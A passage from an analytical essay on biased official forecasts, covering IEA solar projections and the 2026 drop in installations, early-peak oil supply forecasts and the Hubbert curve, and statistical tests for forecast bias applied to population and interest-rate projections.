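The IEA attributed the 2022 increase to high fossil fuel prices and to policies governments introduced after Russia invaded Ukraine. It would be unfair to expect a forecaster to have foreseen these in 2020. But almost half of the total increase came in the 2021 edition, before the invasion.

Even the raised forecasts look low now. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA counts about 800 GW of new renewables in 2025 and expects 733 GW in 2026. The total for those two years is more than the 2021 edition expected for its whole five-year forecast period.

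### Why the lines were flat

The best-documented cause is the IEA's assumption about policy. The agency defined its scenarios by policy, and the wide gaps between them in Koomey's plot show how much its forecasts depended on that choice. Paolo Frankl, who headed the IEA's renewables division, told journalists in 2016 that "attracting investment really depends on policies". This explains why the agency would not project faster growth without new laws, but not why growth should stop under existing ones. As Koomey points out, if policy produced the earlier growth, keeping the same policy ought to sustain that growth.

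The IEA's cost assumptions also lagged behind actual prices, though the figures come from critics. Evans notes that solar costs kept falling faster than the agency expected. Christian Breyer, of the LUT team, told him that the IEA's capital costs were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis said that the IEA assumed solar costs would fall 4% a year, when 5–10% was more likely. Over five years, costs would fall 18% at the IEA's rate and 23–41% at Buckley's. Overestimating costs makes a forecast too low, but it can't alone produce a forecast of flat installations, because a technology that gets 4% cheaper every year should still gain some buyers.

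The IEA's five-year reports explicitly listed grid integration among the obstacles to their accelerated case. For the Outlook, limits on how much solar a grid can take are mostly inferred. Koomey suspected that its model had a built-in ceiling on the share of wind and solar because he had seen such ceilings elsewhere. He recalled that he and his colleagues had found three levels of arbitrary limits on wind power in the US government's National Energy Modeling System. These limits held wind back even under high carbon taxes. He had no such evidence about the IEA's model, and he noted that such a ceiling should not affect the first year of a projection, when solar was still a small part of the supply.

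The LUT researchers think the model leaves out cheap ways of absorbing midday power. Their investigation suggests it includes only large utility batteries, not home batteries or parked electric cars, and the 2022 net-zero scenario turns little surplus electricity into fuel. Both limitations would make solar look harder to accommodate than it is.

A direct limit on how fast annual installations can grow would fit the flat lines best, since it could take effect at once. Energy modellers use such limits to stop a model from switching to the cheapest technology overnight. The IEA may have set one tight enough to stop growth altogether, but that is a guess from the shape of the lines.

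### The fall in 2026

Installations are now falling. The IEA's *Renewables 2026*, published in November, expects the world to install 547 GW of solar in 2026, 14% less than in 2025 and the first drop in over a decade, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. BNEF expects almost the same, but it reached that figure late. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives its successive forecasts:

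| Date of BNEF's forecast | World in 2026 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 649 GW | 341 GW |
| August 2026 | 649 GW | About 311 GW |
| October 2026 | 584 GW | 271 GW |
| November 2026 | 556 GW | 243 GW |

If the November figure is right, the August one was 17% too high. BNEF remarks on the shift to overestimating growth, which most solar analysts had seriously underestimated for nearly two decades.

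The expected fall in global installations is mainly due to changes in China. Until June 2025, developers there received a fixed payment for their power. Since then they have had to compete in auctions and sell on the open market, where midday prices have collapsed in the provinces with the most solar. Large state-owned developers typically want a return of 6.5%, while others want 8%, and they are postponing projects that no longer meet these targets. BNEF expects installations in China to fall by 140 GW from 2025. Its figures imply a rise of 15% in the rest of the world, from 272 to 313 GW.

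Comparing 2026 with 2025 exaggerates the drop. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) describes how developers hurried to finish projects before the new rules. China installed nearly 370 GW in 2025, 13% more than in 2024, and some of those panels would otherwise have gone up in 2026. If installations fall 37% in 2026, as BNEF expects, the two years will average about 302 GW, some 8% below the 2024 level. The rush therefore accounts for much of the drop, but Chinese growth has stopped even without it.

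The early rush in 2025 also distorts the fall of almost 55% in Chinese installations over the first nine months of 2026. Suppose three quarters of the 2025 panels were installed by the end of September, which seems a cautious guess given the rush. If the 2025 total is 100, the first nine months come to 75 in 2025 and about 34 in 2026. BNEF's forecast for all of 2026 is about 63, which leaves 29 for the last quarter, compared with 25 a year earlier. So if BNEF is right, Chinese installations are already growing again from their low point after the reform.

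### Panels missing from the statistics

Estimates of the solar capacity installed worldwide in 2025 range from IRENA's 510 GW to 698 GW from the IEA's Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme (IEA PVPS), a research network that keeps its own count. Between them are the IEA's main figure of 634 GW, BNEF's 655 GW and SolarPower Europe's 664 GW. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) lists at least 608 GW, plus a possible 90 GW from expert estimates. The IEA raised its main figure from 605 GW in April to 634 GW in November. That 29 GW revision is a third as large as the 87 GW fall in annual installations it now forecasts.

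Some of the uncertainty comes from panels that no government has recorded. In November the IEA reported that many developing countries import far more Chinese panels than they officially record as installed. Households and firms with unreliable grid power install small systems independently, and statistical offices cannot easily count these because most never connect to the grid. But EcoPortal's *La AIE detecta una brecha masiva entre la importación de paneles solares* (2026) adds that traders re-export some of the panels to avoid tariffs, so not every imported panel is installed in the country that imported it.

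In Africa, for example, IRENA puts solar additions in 2025 at 4.6 GW, while the energy think tank Ember, which models likely installations from Chinese customs data, estimates 12 GW. Africa imported about 26 GW of Chinese solar equipment that year and reported installing about 10 GW, according to EconoTimes' *Africa's Solar Imports Outpace Official Additions as Distributed Power Expands* (2026). Satellite surveys have found over 50% more large solar farms there than official records show, but after adjusting for those farms, the IEA still could not account for nearly 30 GW of the imports since 2020. About 15% of the imports were cells for local factories, and Africa exported almost 6 GW of panels in 2025.

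Unrecorded panels make actual installations higher in every year, but they make the fall smaller only if there were more of them in 2026 than in 2025. There may have been, since panel exports from China to Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia jumped between March and May 2026, when conflict in the Middle East disrupted energy markets.

Off-grid systems are very unlikely to cancel the forecast drop in annual installations. The IEA expects almost 80 GW of off-grid solar in 2026–2031, two and a half times as much as in 2020–2025. The annual average would rise from about 5 to about 13 GW, and the extra 8 GW is less than a tenth of the forecast drop. The agency's forecast already includes off-grid systems (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), so adding them again would count some of them twice.

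### Who expected the fall

In October 2025, four months after the Chinese reform, the IEA forecast that annual installations would slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, citing China and the United States as the reasons. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported this as a downgrade. The agency was right about the direction and main cause of the slowdown, but not its size.

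S&P Global, a data and research company, was more definite, predicting that global solar additions would fall for the first time in 2026 because no other region could make up for the decline in China, as reported in Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026*. SolarPower Europe forecast a fall of 8% in its central case and 25% in its low case, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity* (2026). Current estimates of a 14–15% fall lie between the two. In August, BNEF, whose past forecasts were less known for pessimism, still expected 649 GW.

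The older Outlooks were still far too low. The 2018 edition implied about 100 GW of installations in 2026, and even after the fall the world is installing more than five times that. The forecasters who predicted the drop had a specific reason, since a change in the largest market's rules had already taken effect. The older IEA projections, by contrast, had growth ending in the year they were published, whichever year that was.

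The fall in installations after China changed its rules, even though panels were cheap, gives some support to the IEA's view that policy drives solar. But this fall followed a change in policy, whereas the New Policies Scenario had growth stopping while governments kept renewing their support.

### A pause or a lasting turn

Both the IEA and BNEF expect growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. The IEA's forecast for 2030 is 632 GW, almost exactly the 2025 figure, and BNEF's is 658 GW. That is growth of about 4% a year from the 2026 low. BNEF has cut its 2030 forecast by more than 200 GW since mid-2025, so it does not treat the Chinese slump as a one-year event.

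The case for a lasting slowdown is that several large markets are saturated. Their solar farms now produce more at midday than the grid can use, so operators have to switch some off and the rest sell their power for very little. This makes new farms less profitable. Governments then cut their support. Growth in annual installations had also been slowing before 2026. On the IEA PVPS count, they rose 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS* (2026).

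On the other side, growth outside China is substantial, and batteries could relieve the saturation by moving midday power to the evening. China's official plans are also a poor guide to the most it will install. The government's target for 2030 implies only about 190 GW of new wind and solar a year, and the IEA expects China to exceed the target by almost 30%. China passed its previous 2030 target, 1,200 GW of wind and solar, in July 2024, roughly six years early. In 2022 the IEA had expected China to reach it five years early, as Gabbatiss reported.

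The evidence suggests that annual installations will not grow as fast as they did in the early 2020s, at least for a few years. The evidence is much weaker that the world will install no more solar capacity in 2030 than it did in 2025. Similar projections were wrong for two decades, although this time the IEA can point to low midday prices and an actual fall in installations. China's figures for 2027 should help settle the question, because they will allow the first comparison of two full years under the new rules.

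## Oil supply: forecasts of an early peak

Forecasts of oil supply usually showed growth turning into decline, rather than just stopping as in the IEA's solar forecasts. From the early 1980s, official forecasters expected output outside OPEC (the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, a cartel that includes the large Persian Gulf producers) to rise for a few years, peak and then fall. When output kept rising, they forecast a later and higher peak. OPEC supplies the part of world demand that other producers don't meet, so each forecast also implied that importing countries would soon depend more on the Persian Gulf.

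### Official forecasts for output outside OPEC

In 1980 and 1981 a group at Stanford University ran ten leading models of the oil market on the same assumptions. Edward Porter of the American Petroleum Institute, the US industry's trade body, later compared five of them with the outcome in a chapter of the Energy Modeling Forum's *International Oil Supplies and Demands*. The US Department of Energy's model forecast that supply outside OPEC would grow by 3.4 million barrels a day between 1980 and 1989, but it grew by 6.1 million. A model that Nazli Choucri built at MIT came close, at 6.3 million, but the other three missed by more than the department's did.

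These models' oil price forecasts were also far too high. Even the closest was 30% too high by 1985 and more than 200% too high from 1986 to 1989. High prices encourage drilling, so with the correct prices the models would presumably have forecast even less oil. In the department's model, net exports from communist countries also soon fell to zero, whereas they actually rose by 1.1 million barrels a day between 1980 and 1988.

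The department's 1990 outlook forecast that output would peak in 1994 in western Europe, mainly the North Sea, and in 1993 in a group it called "other countries", mostly developing ones outside OPEC. It expected the second group's output to be about 0.5 million barrels a day below the peak by 2000. Porter thought the second forecast extremely conservative. Those countries had 100 billion barrels of proved reserves (oil that companies have already found and can produce at a profit), enough for 29 years at the 1989 rate. If their output grew 2% a year and they found no more oil, they would still have more than 13 years' worth in 2000, whereas US producers commonly worked with ten or less. Even excluding Mexico, which held over half of the reserves, the group had about 18 years' worth.

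In *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism* (1997), Morris Adelman and Michael Lynch, both then at MIT, put oil production outside OPEC, the United States and the former Soviet Union at 26 million barrels a day in 1996 and rising. The highest of three paths forecast by geologists at the US Geological Survey had peaked at 24 million in 2001. The IEA titled a 1996 publication "The Peak Recedes Again". Private forecasters did no better. In 1986 the consultancy Petroconsultants called a decline outside OPEC "imminent" and "unstoppable", but ten years later non-OPEC countries produced 15% more. Adelman and Lynch described nearly every forecast of the period as an early peak, followed within three to five years by decline almost everywhere except the Persian Gulf.

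The pattern continued after the 1990s. Lynch returned to it in MasterResource's *Predicting New Oil Field Discoveries* (2018), plotting the Department of Energy's successive forecasts for developing countries outside OPEC as a typical case. By then, the department's statistical agency projected continued growth outside OPEC, while the IEA and OPEC projected a peak and a decline.

Adelman and Lynch had a stake in this argument. They wrote that limits on oil resources "are a phantom", and Lynch, who became a consultant, campaigned for decades against the idea of an imminent peak. In an interview with MasterResource, a free-market blog, Lynch says that a review of one of his early models found it almost exactly right for every region outside OPEC. The forecasts they cite are real, but they chose which ones to cite, so a complete series of one agency's forecasts is better evidence.

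### US crude oil before and during the shale boom

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook* and periodically compares old editions with actual outcomes in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*. For crude oil, the comparison begins with a long decline in US output, from 9.0 million barrels a day in 1985 to 5.1 million in 2005, which the agency forecast fairly well. The 1985 *Outlook* forecast 6.53 million for 1995, and actual output was 6.56 million. The 1991 *Outlook*'s forecast for 2003 was 17% too low.

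The 2003 to 2006 editions erred in the other direction because they expected a small recovery. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) shows that the 2005 edition's figure for 2008 was more than 22% too high. Anyone who studied the agency's recent record at that point would have concluded that its forecasts were too optimistic.

Then drilling companies learned to get oil out of shale by drilling horizontally and cracking the rock with water at high pressure. US output rose from 5.0 million barrels a day in 2008 to 12.2 million in 2019. The table shows successive editions' forecasts for 2019, in millions of barrels a day, and the year of highest output up to 2021.

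| Edition | Forecast for 2019 | Signed error | Highest year, up to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.1 | −51% | 2021 |
| 2012 | 6.6 | −46% | 2020 |
| 2013 | 7.5 | −38% | 2019 |
| 2014 | 9.6 | −22% | 2019 |
| 2015 | 10.6 | −14% | 2020 |
| 2016 | 9.2 | −25% | 2015 |
| 2018 | 10.4 | −15% | 2021 |
| 2019 | 12.0 | −2% | 2021 |

The 2013 edition forecast that output would rise to 7.5 million barrels a day by 2016 and stay near that level until a slight peak in 2019. Actual output almost reached 7.5 million in 2013. The next edition kept the peak in 2019 but raised it by 2.1 million barrels a day, and the one after that raised it again and moved it to 2020. As in the 1981 exercise, prices cannot explain the error. The 2013 edition assumed that imported crude would cost $114 a barrel in 2019, but it cost $58.

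The 2013 edition's forecast was closer on the year of the peak than on its level. US oil output did fall after 2019, when the pandemic cut demand, but output in 2019 was 63% above the forecast peak.

The 2016 edition was less accurate than the one before it, partly because of a real downturn. Oil prices had halved, and output fell in 2016. The agency expected output to fall again in 2017 and then recover so slowly that it would still be just below its 2015 level in 2021. By 2018 actual output was well above that level. The 2019 and 2020 editions finally reflected the boom and forecast 13.7 million barrels a day for 2021. This time the forecasts were 22% too high, because of the pandemic, and output did not reach 13.7 million until 2025.

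Since the 1994 edition, about two thirds of the EIA's projections of US crude output have been too low, and the average error has been 19%. The same review finds that many of the agency's other forecasts also err mostly in one direction, some too high and others too low. The record therefore supports a narrower criticism than Lynch's. The EIA forecast a long decline well, but was slow to recognize the boom that a new technique made possible.

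### The Hubbert curve

Many forecasts of a peak rest on a method that the American geophysicist M. King Hubbert used in 1956. It treats the oil in a region as a fixed stock and assumes that annual production follows this equation:

annual production = *λ* × *Q* × (1 − *Q*/*U*)

Here *Q* is the oil produced so far, *U* is the total the region will ever produce, and *λ* is a constant that sets how quickly production rises and falls. Production is low at the start, when *Q* is small, and near the end, when almost all of *U* has been produced and the bracket is close to zero. It is highest when half of *U* has been produced. Annual production plotted over time forms a symmetrical bell curve.

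In *Oil supply challenges* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the geologist Peter Wells applied the method to every country outside OPEC and the former Soviet Union. His best fit gave a total (*U*) of 976 billion barrels and a *λ* of 0.054, which implies a maximum output of *λU*/4, or 13.2 billion barrels a year (36 million a day). The method puts the peak at half the total, 488 billion barrels, and these countries had produced 466 billion by the end of 2003, so it implied a peak in less than two years. With the former Soviet Union included, Wells expected non-OPEC output to peak by 2011 and fall to 33–37 million barrels a day by 2025, whereas the EIA forecast 54 million. Data up to 2003 contained no sign of the shale boom, and US output alone has risen by about 8.5 million barrels a day since 2005.

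The weak point is *U*, because nobody can measure it in advance. Suppose the world has used 900 billion barrels and produces 25 billion a year. If *U* is 2,000 billion, the halfway mark is 1,000 billion and the peak is 4 years away. If *U* is 3,000 billion, the halfway mark is 1,500 billion and the peak is 24 years away. The table also includes two totals that Adelman and Lynch report: Hubbert's 1,250 billion for the world and the US Geological Survey's 2,400 billion from the 1990s.

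| Total (billion barrels) | Halfway mark | Left before the peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 625 | −275 | 11 years ago |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | In 4 years |
| 2,400 | 1,200 | 300 | In 12 years |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | In 24 years |

Every 50 billion barrels added to the total therefore delays the peak by a year. If estimates of the total grow by 50 billion barrels a year, the peak stays the same number of years away. Colin Campbell, a retired oil geologist and Hubbert's best-known successor, raised his estimate of the world total from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002 (Lynch, *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). With production at 25 billion barrels a year, the increase over those 13 years delays the peak by seven and a half years.

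Estimates grow partly because companies keep finding more oil in and around fields they already know. When BP found the Forties field in the North Sea in 1970, it put the proved reserves at 1.8 billion barrels. According to Adelman and Lynch, by 1995 Forties and the smaller fields connected to it had produced 3.6 billion barrels and had 2.8 billion left. They argued that any such total is a forecast of future technology, so they thought no estimate of it could be right.

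Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues (2009) were more sympathetic to the method in *Global Oil Depletion*, a review for the publicly funded UK Energy Research Centre. They noted that one extra billion barrels delays the world peak by only a few days (about a week in the example above). They put the total between 2,000 and 4,300 billion barrels and found that, for a wide range of assumptions, the peak fell between 2009 and 2031. This range of dates is narrower than the example suggests because demand grows. If production rises 2% a year, the peak for a total of 3,000 billion barrels is about 20 years away instead of 24.

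Sorrell and colleagues also found that most regions had peaked well before they had produced half their oil. On its own, that would make the dates from Hubbert's rule too late. The dates were too early because forecasters underestimated the total amount of recoverable oil. Sorrell and colleagues agreed that such forecasts had been too pessimistic because they neglected reserve growth and new cycles of production.

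### The horizon effect

Official forecasts had a shape similar to a bell curve, though the forecasters mostly didn't fit one. Lynch attributes this to what he calls a horizon effect. An analyst can list the projects that companies have already approved, but not the fields they will find and develop ten years later. If the analyst leaves out those unknown fields, forecast supply grows until the list ends and then falls as existing fields run down.

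For example, in a hypothetical region that produces 10 million barrels a day, existing output declines 4% a year and new projects add 0.6 million barrels a day each year. Companies plan projects four years ahead, and the forecaster counts only the projects already planned.

| Million barrels a day | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
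| Forecast made in year 0 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Forecast made in year 4 | | 10.8 | 11.4 | 9.7 |

The first forecast peaks in year 4 at 10.8 million, and the second in year 8 at 11.4 million. Each is exactly right for four years and about 20% too low four years after that. The predicted peak moves later and higher in every edition, even though the forecaster has made no mistake about any field.

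Some analysts defend leaving out future discoveries as caution. Lynch replies that a region where companies have found oil every year for decades will very probably yield more, and that assuming discoveries will drop to zero is a radical forecast. His argument is convincing for places with a long history of discovery, but less so for places where access depends on a government. For example, he complained in a 1995 paper that forecasters had predicted a decline in Venezuela's output. *Rethinking Supply Curves*, his 2014 slide presentation, includes Venezuela among the countries where the world has lost supply.

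The decline rate matters just as much, and Adelman and Lynch accused forecasters of setting it too high. The example uses 4%, the minimum rate that Sorrell and colleagues estimated for all producing fields worldwide. At that rate, the industry in 2009 had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year to keep output level. A forecaster who leaves out even a few years of new projects will therefore predict a steep fall.

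### Declines that did arrive

In his most famous forecast, made in 1956, Hubbert estimated that US oil output would peak between 1966 and 1971. It peaked in 1970 and did not exceed that level until 2018. Adelman and Lynch asked whether exhaustion or cheap imported oil caused the peak, and Linden (1998), in *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price*, attributed it entirely to the world market. Under either explanation, the forecast would have been just as useful to someone planning in 1960.

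Hubbert's method did worse on American natural gas. He expected production to peak in 1975 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year, but in 1996, after a long period of price controls, it was 20 trillion and rising.

The North Sea also peaked. The Department of Energy had forecast a peak for western Europe in 1994, about five years too early, but in 1997 Campbell forecast a European peak in 1999, followed by a decline of 7% a year. In 2003 Lynch mocked the predicted decline because output had fallen only 2.4% in 2001 and less than 1% in 2002. His judgment was premature, because by 2023 the UK produced roughly a quarter of what it had in 1999, an average fall of nearly 6% a year. In 1991 Campbell had made a much worse forecast, that UK output would fall 10% a year through a decade in which it did not fall.

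Sorrell and colleagues compared forecasts of world oil supply and concluded that conventional oil production was likely to peak before 2030, with a significant risk of a peak before 2020. They considered forecasts of a later peak optimistic at best. Their definition of conventional oil excludes oil sands and other substitutes, and the accuracy of their forecast depends partly on whether oil from fractured shale counts as conventional. Shale oil made the risk of a peak in total supply before 2020 look overstated.

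### When the optimists overshot

Forecasters who expected growth have also been wrong, sometimes for years. *Reliability of oil supply, demand forecasts challenged*, in Oil & Gas Journal, describes a Deutsche Bank study of forecasts since 2001, which found that the IEA, OPEC and the Department of Energy had all been too optimistic about growth outside OPEC. In *Peak Denial*, the peak-oil writer Richard Heinberg points out that none of the official forecasters foresaw crude output staying flat for seven years from 2005, or the price of $147 a barrel in 2008. Lynch concedes part of this in his 2014 slides, which describe the optimists after 1999 as triumphant "and wrong".

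His own forecast from the mid-1990s was also wrong. According to Mother Jones, the world produced just under 74 million barrels a day of conventional oil in 2008. Campbell's pessimistic forecast was 4.8 million too low, much closer than Lynch's, which was more than 12 million too high. This is weak evidence because it covers only one year, in a period of high prices and lost supply.

The EIA's long-range world forecasts were higher still. In 1998 Linden endorsed the EIA's projection that the world would be able to produce 118.7 million barrels a day in 2020. Actual consumption was about 100 million in 2019, before the pandemic. The agency's 2007 forecast for 2030 was nearly 118 million, but it cut that by 14 million within three years, according to Econbrowser's *EIA*. US output began to double soon after those cuts.

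### Supply forecasts in late 2026

US output is still growing. In September, EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecast a record average of 13.8 million barrels a day for 2026, up from 13.7 million in 2025. In October, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) raised that forecast to 13.9 million and predicted 14.3 million for 2027. In November, EIA (2026) reported that two new projects on Alaska's North Slope should raise the state's output by 13% in 2027, after decades of decline.

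World supply is harder to interpret because war in the Middle East has cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz, forcing producers there to shut wells that could otherwise be running. Output has fallen because export routes are blocked, which reveals almost nothing about how much oil is left, so the fall should not count as a success for anyone who predicted a peak. The market before the war did not support such predictions either. Around 2020, bank analysts warned that low investment and fading shale growth would leave the world short of oil by the mid-2020s. By December 2025, *Learning from oil's supercycle miss* (Casey, 2025) was describing talk of a glut instead.

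The date of the recovery has also been hard to forecast. In July the agency raised its forecast of world output as shipping through the strait picked up, according to World Oil's *EIA boosts oil production forecast after Strait of Hormuz reopening* (2026). In October it still assumed that flows would be constrained for the rest of the year, though September's shut-in production was the lowest since the fighting began. It expected convoys and bypass routes to restore exports gradually, and forecast an average price of $105 a barrel for the last quarter, $14 more than a month earlier. If Gulf output stayed low long after the routes reopened, with prices high and companies free to drill, a lasting decline would become a more plausible explanation, although damaged equipment and cancelled investment could have much the same effect for a few years.

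The IEA's best-known forecast peak is now in oil demand, and its date has moved both earlier and later. In its 2022 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projected that oil demand would level off in the mid-2030s in the Stated Policies Scenario. The 2023 and 2024 editions brought the peak forward to before 2030. The 2025 edition put it around 2030 and restored a Current Policies Scenario in which demand is still growing in 2050. Mills and Atkinson (2025) fiercely criticise the 2024 edition in *Energy Delusions*, and a RealClearWire opinion piece, *Expert Study Shows Sanity Returning to Global Oil Forecasts* (2026), blames years of low demand forecasts for discouraging investment in supply. Both come from commentators who favour more oil production. Finley (2024), in *What's Happening to Oil Market Forecasts?*, finds that the demand forecasts of the IEA, OPEC and the EIA have moved further apart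 since the pandemic. It is too early to judge the forecast dates, and a fall in consumption in 2026 would be weak evidence for an early peak, since people also buy less oil when a war makes it scarce and expensive.

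## How to test for the error, and what audits of official forecasters show

Much of the evidence against the oil and solar forecasters comes from critics who chose which forecasts to show, so it can't establish how common the mistake is. A fair test needs rules that the tester sets before looking at any errors. It has four steps:

1. Collect every vintage of the forecast, including the unremarkable ones, along with the outcomes.
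2. Pick a horizon, such as three years ahead, and compute every vintage's signed error (forecast minus outcome) at that distance.
3. Work out how two simple benchmarks would have done from the same starting dates: a no-change forecast, which holds the latest value flat, and a trend-continuation forecast, which extends the recent growth rate.
4. List what successive vintages forecast for one particular year, and check whether past revisions predict the next one.

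Vintages have to be compared at the same forecast horizon because errors usually grow the further ahead a forecast looks. Otherwise a recent vintage looks better than an old one simply because only its short-range forecasts can be checked so far.

Comparing a biased forecast with two benchmarks, no change and trend continuation, shows whether the forecast is still useful. If a body errs in one direction but still beats both benchmarks, planners should correct its numbers for the bias and keep using them. A forecast that growth will stop sooner than it does will be less accurate than trend continuation. If the forecast also gets the direction of change wrong, as forecasts of a fertility recovery did, it will be less accurate than assuming no change too.

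The check on revisions follows William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, who called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. That information includes the forecaster's own earlier forecasts. Suppose a ministry raised its forecast by 10 last year and usually follows such a rise with another 5. It could have raised the forecast by 15 straight away. If a forecaster is efficient, nobody can predict its next revision from the earlier ones. The simplest version of the check fits this line to the revisions:

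next revision = *a* + *b* × (last revision) + a random error

For an efficient forecaster, *a* and *b* are both zero. A positive *b* means the forecaster responds to news gradually. If *a* is not zero, the revisions drift in one direction.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had already found that forecasters absorb news slowly, as they would if they disliked making large, sudden changes. Forecasters who predict reversals too early and forecasters who are slow to accept that a boom has ended will both make positively correlated revisions, so an auditor needs the sign of the errors to tell them apart.

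### The test on an invented series

The invented series introduced at the start grows 25% a year from 100, and the forecaster always expects it to stay at its latest value. By year 5 it reaches 305.

| Forecast made in | Forecast for year 5 | Revision | Signed error | As a share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | | −205 | −67% |
| Year 1 | 125 | +25 | −180 | −59% |
| Year 2 | 156 | +31 | −149 | −49% |
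| Year 3 | 195 | +39 | −110 | −36% |
| Year 4 | 244 | +49 | −61 | −20% |

The errors shrink down the column, which looks like learning. But this is only because year 5 is getting closer. At a fixed horizon of three years, every vintage misses by the same 49%. The forecaster exactly ties with the no-change benchmark, and a trend-continuation forecast would have been right every time. (Real series are less tidy, and trend continuation would have been badly wrong for solar in 2010.)

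Every revision is upward, and each forecast is 1.25 times the one before. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could have guessed the fourth forecast, 195, from the first three, 100, 125 and 156.

In percentage terms all four revisions are identical, at 25%, so the size of one can't be correlated with the size of the next. A tester who worked in percentages and looked only at *b* would find no sign of the error, even though the average revision is far from zero, so it is worth checking both *b* and the average.

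Another advantage of this check is that it works before the outcome is known. The UN has already cut its forecast of South Korea's fertility around 2050 by enough to raise doubts about how it made its earlier forecasts.

### Why overlapping vintages are not independent evidence

The five errors in the table are not independent. The first, −205, is the sum of five years of growth that the forecaster missed: 25, 31, 39, 49 and 61. The second is the sum of the last four, so the two forecasts share 180 of those 205 units of error.

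The same thing happens at a fixed horizon. Five-year forecasts from two consecutive annual vintages cover four of the same years. If the yearly surprises are independent and about the same size, the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is 0.6 for vintages two years apart and reaches zero only when they are five years apart. The average of errors from 20 consecutive vintages is therefore only about as reliable as the average of four independent errors.

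If the 20 errors were independent, an unbiased forecaster would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of making them all on the same side. Keeping only every fifth vintage leaves four errors that don't overlap, and an unbiased forecaster would make all four on the same side one time in eight. The true odds for the full set lie between these two, so a long run of misses on one side suggests bias, but much less strongly than it appears to.

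Revisions have the advantage that each change to the forecast for year 5 reflects a different year's news, so an efficient forecaster's revisions to it would be unrelated. However, a forecaster who raises the figure for year 5 will normally raise years 6 and 7 at the same time, and a tester should count those revisions as one event.

### Choosing which series to test

Charts of bad forecasts become famous because the forecasts were bad, so they can't by themselves establish bias. Suppose an agency publishes 40 series, has no bias in any of them, and has made four non-overlapping forecasts of each. On average, five of the 40 series will, by luck, have four forecasts that are all too high or all too low. If a critic published the worst of those five, the chart would look like evidence of bias even though the errors were due to chance.

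The remedy is to test everything the body forecasts. *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s*, an appendix to a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, does this for population. It compares nine sets of projections by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau with the UN's 1998 estimates, country by country.

| Average across countries | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
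|---|---|---|---|
| Official projections, signed error | +1.5% | +3.4% | +5.8% |
| Official projections, size of error | 6.9% | 12.2% | 17.2% |
| No-change forecast, size of error | 17.4% | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Last five years' growth rate continued, size of error | 5.7% | 14.5% | 22.6% |

The benchmarks have an unfair advantage in this table because they start from the 1998 estimates of each base-year population, while the official forecasters had to start from the figures available at the time, which were off by about 3%. After correcting for that, the National Academies found that the official 20-year projections had a third of the error of a no-change forecast and about two thirds of the error of a continued-growth forecast.

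On average, the forecasters projected slightly too much population growth. Subtracting 3% from every 20-year projection would have removed this average bias but left most of the error. The bias was also in the opposite direction from the one that predicting a reversal too early would produce.

A critic could easily have hidden this by charting only the regions where the projections were too high, or only those where they were too low. They were too high in four of six regions, especially Latin America, but too low in the Middle East and North Africa. The 1970s forecasts were also too low for sub-Saharan Africa. About two dozen countries had sudden jumps or falls in population growth, in several cases because of war. Errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for others, but no more biased.

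The EIA's reviews of its own outlooks also cover many series besides crude oil. Natural gas has generally been the hardest fuel to forecast. The agency's outlooks from around 2000 predicted later gas prices that were far too low, and those from around 2009 predicted prices that were far too high because shale drilling made gas cheap. In its 2005 outlook, the agency overestimated total energy use by extending a trend that had stopped. It projected that American use would rise from 98 quadrillion British thermal units in 2003 to 133 quadrillion in 2025, but by 2019 use was still only about 100 quadrillion.

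### Interest rates

Long-term interest rates in rich countries fell for most of the four decades after 1980, and forecasters kept expecting them to rise again. In February 2013 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that the rate on ten-year US government bonds would rise from 2.1% that year to 5.2% in 2017. The rate averaged 2.3% in 2017, so the signed error was +2.9 percentage points. A no-change forecast would have been 0.2 points too low.

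When CBO reviews its own record, it compares its forecasts with the Blue Chip survey of private economists, and the two have made similar errors on interest rates. The errors are therefore unlikely to come from something specific to CBO's procedures. A planner who distrusted the official forecast also had no better alternative, apart from the benchmark.

Interest rates did eventually recover, when few forecasters still expected it. Early in 2021, CBO expected the ten-year rate to be below 2% in 2023, but it averaged about 4%. The turn was sharper in Britain, where financial markets in July 2020 expected the Bank of England's interest rate to be 0.2% in 2024–25, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). The actual rate was 4.9%.

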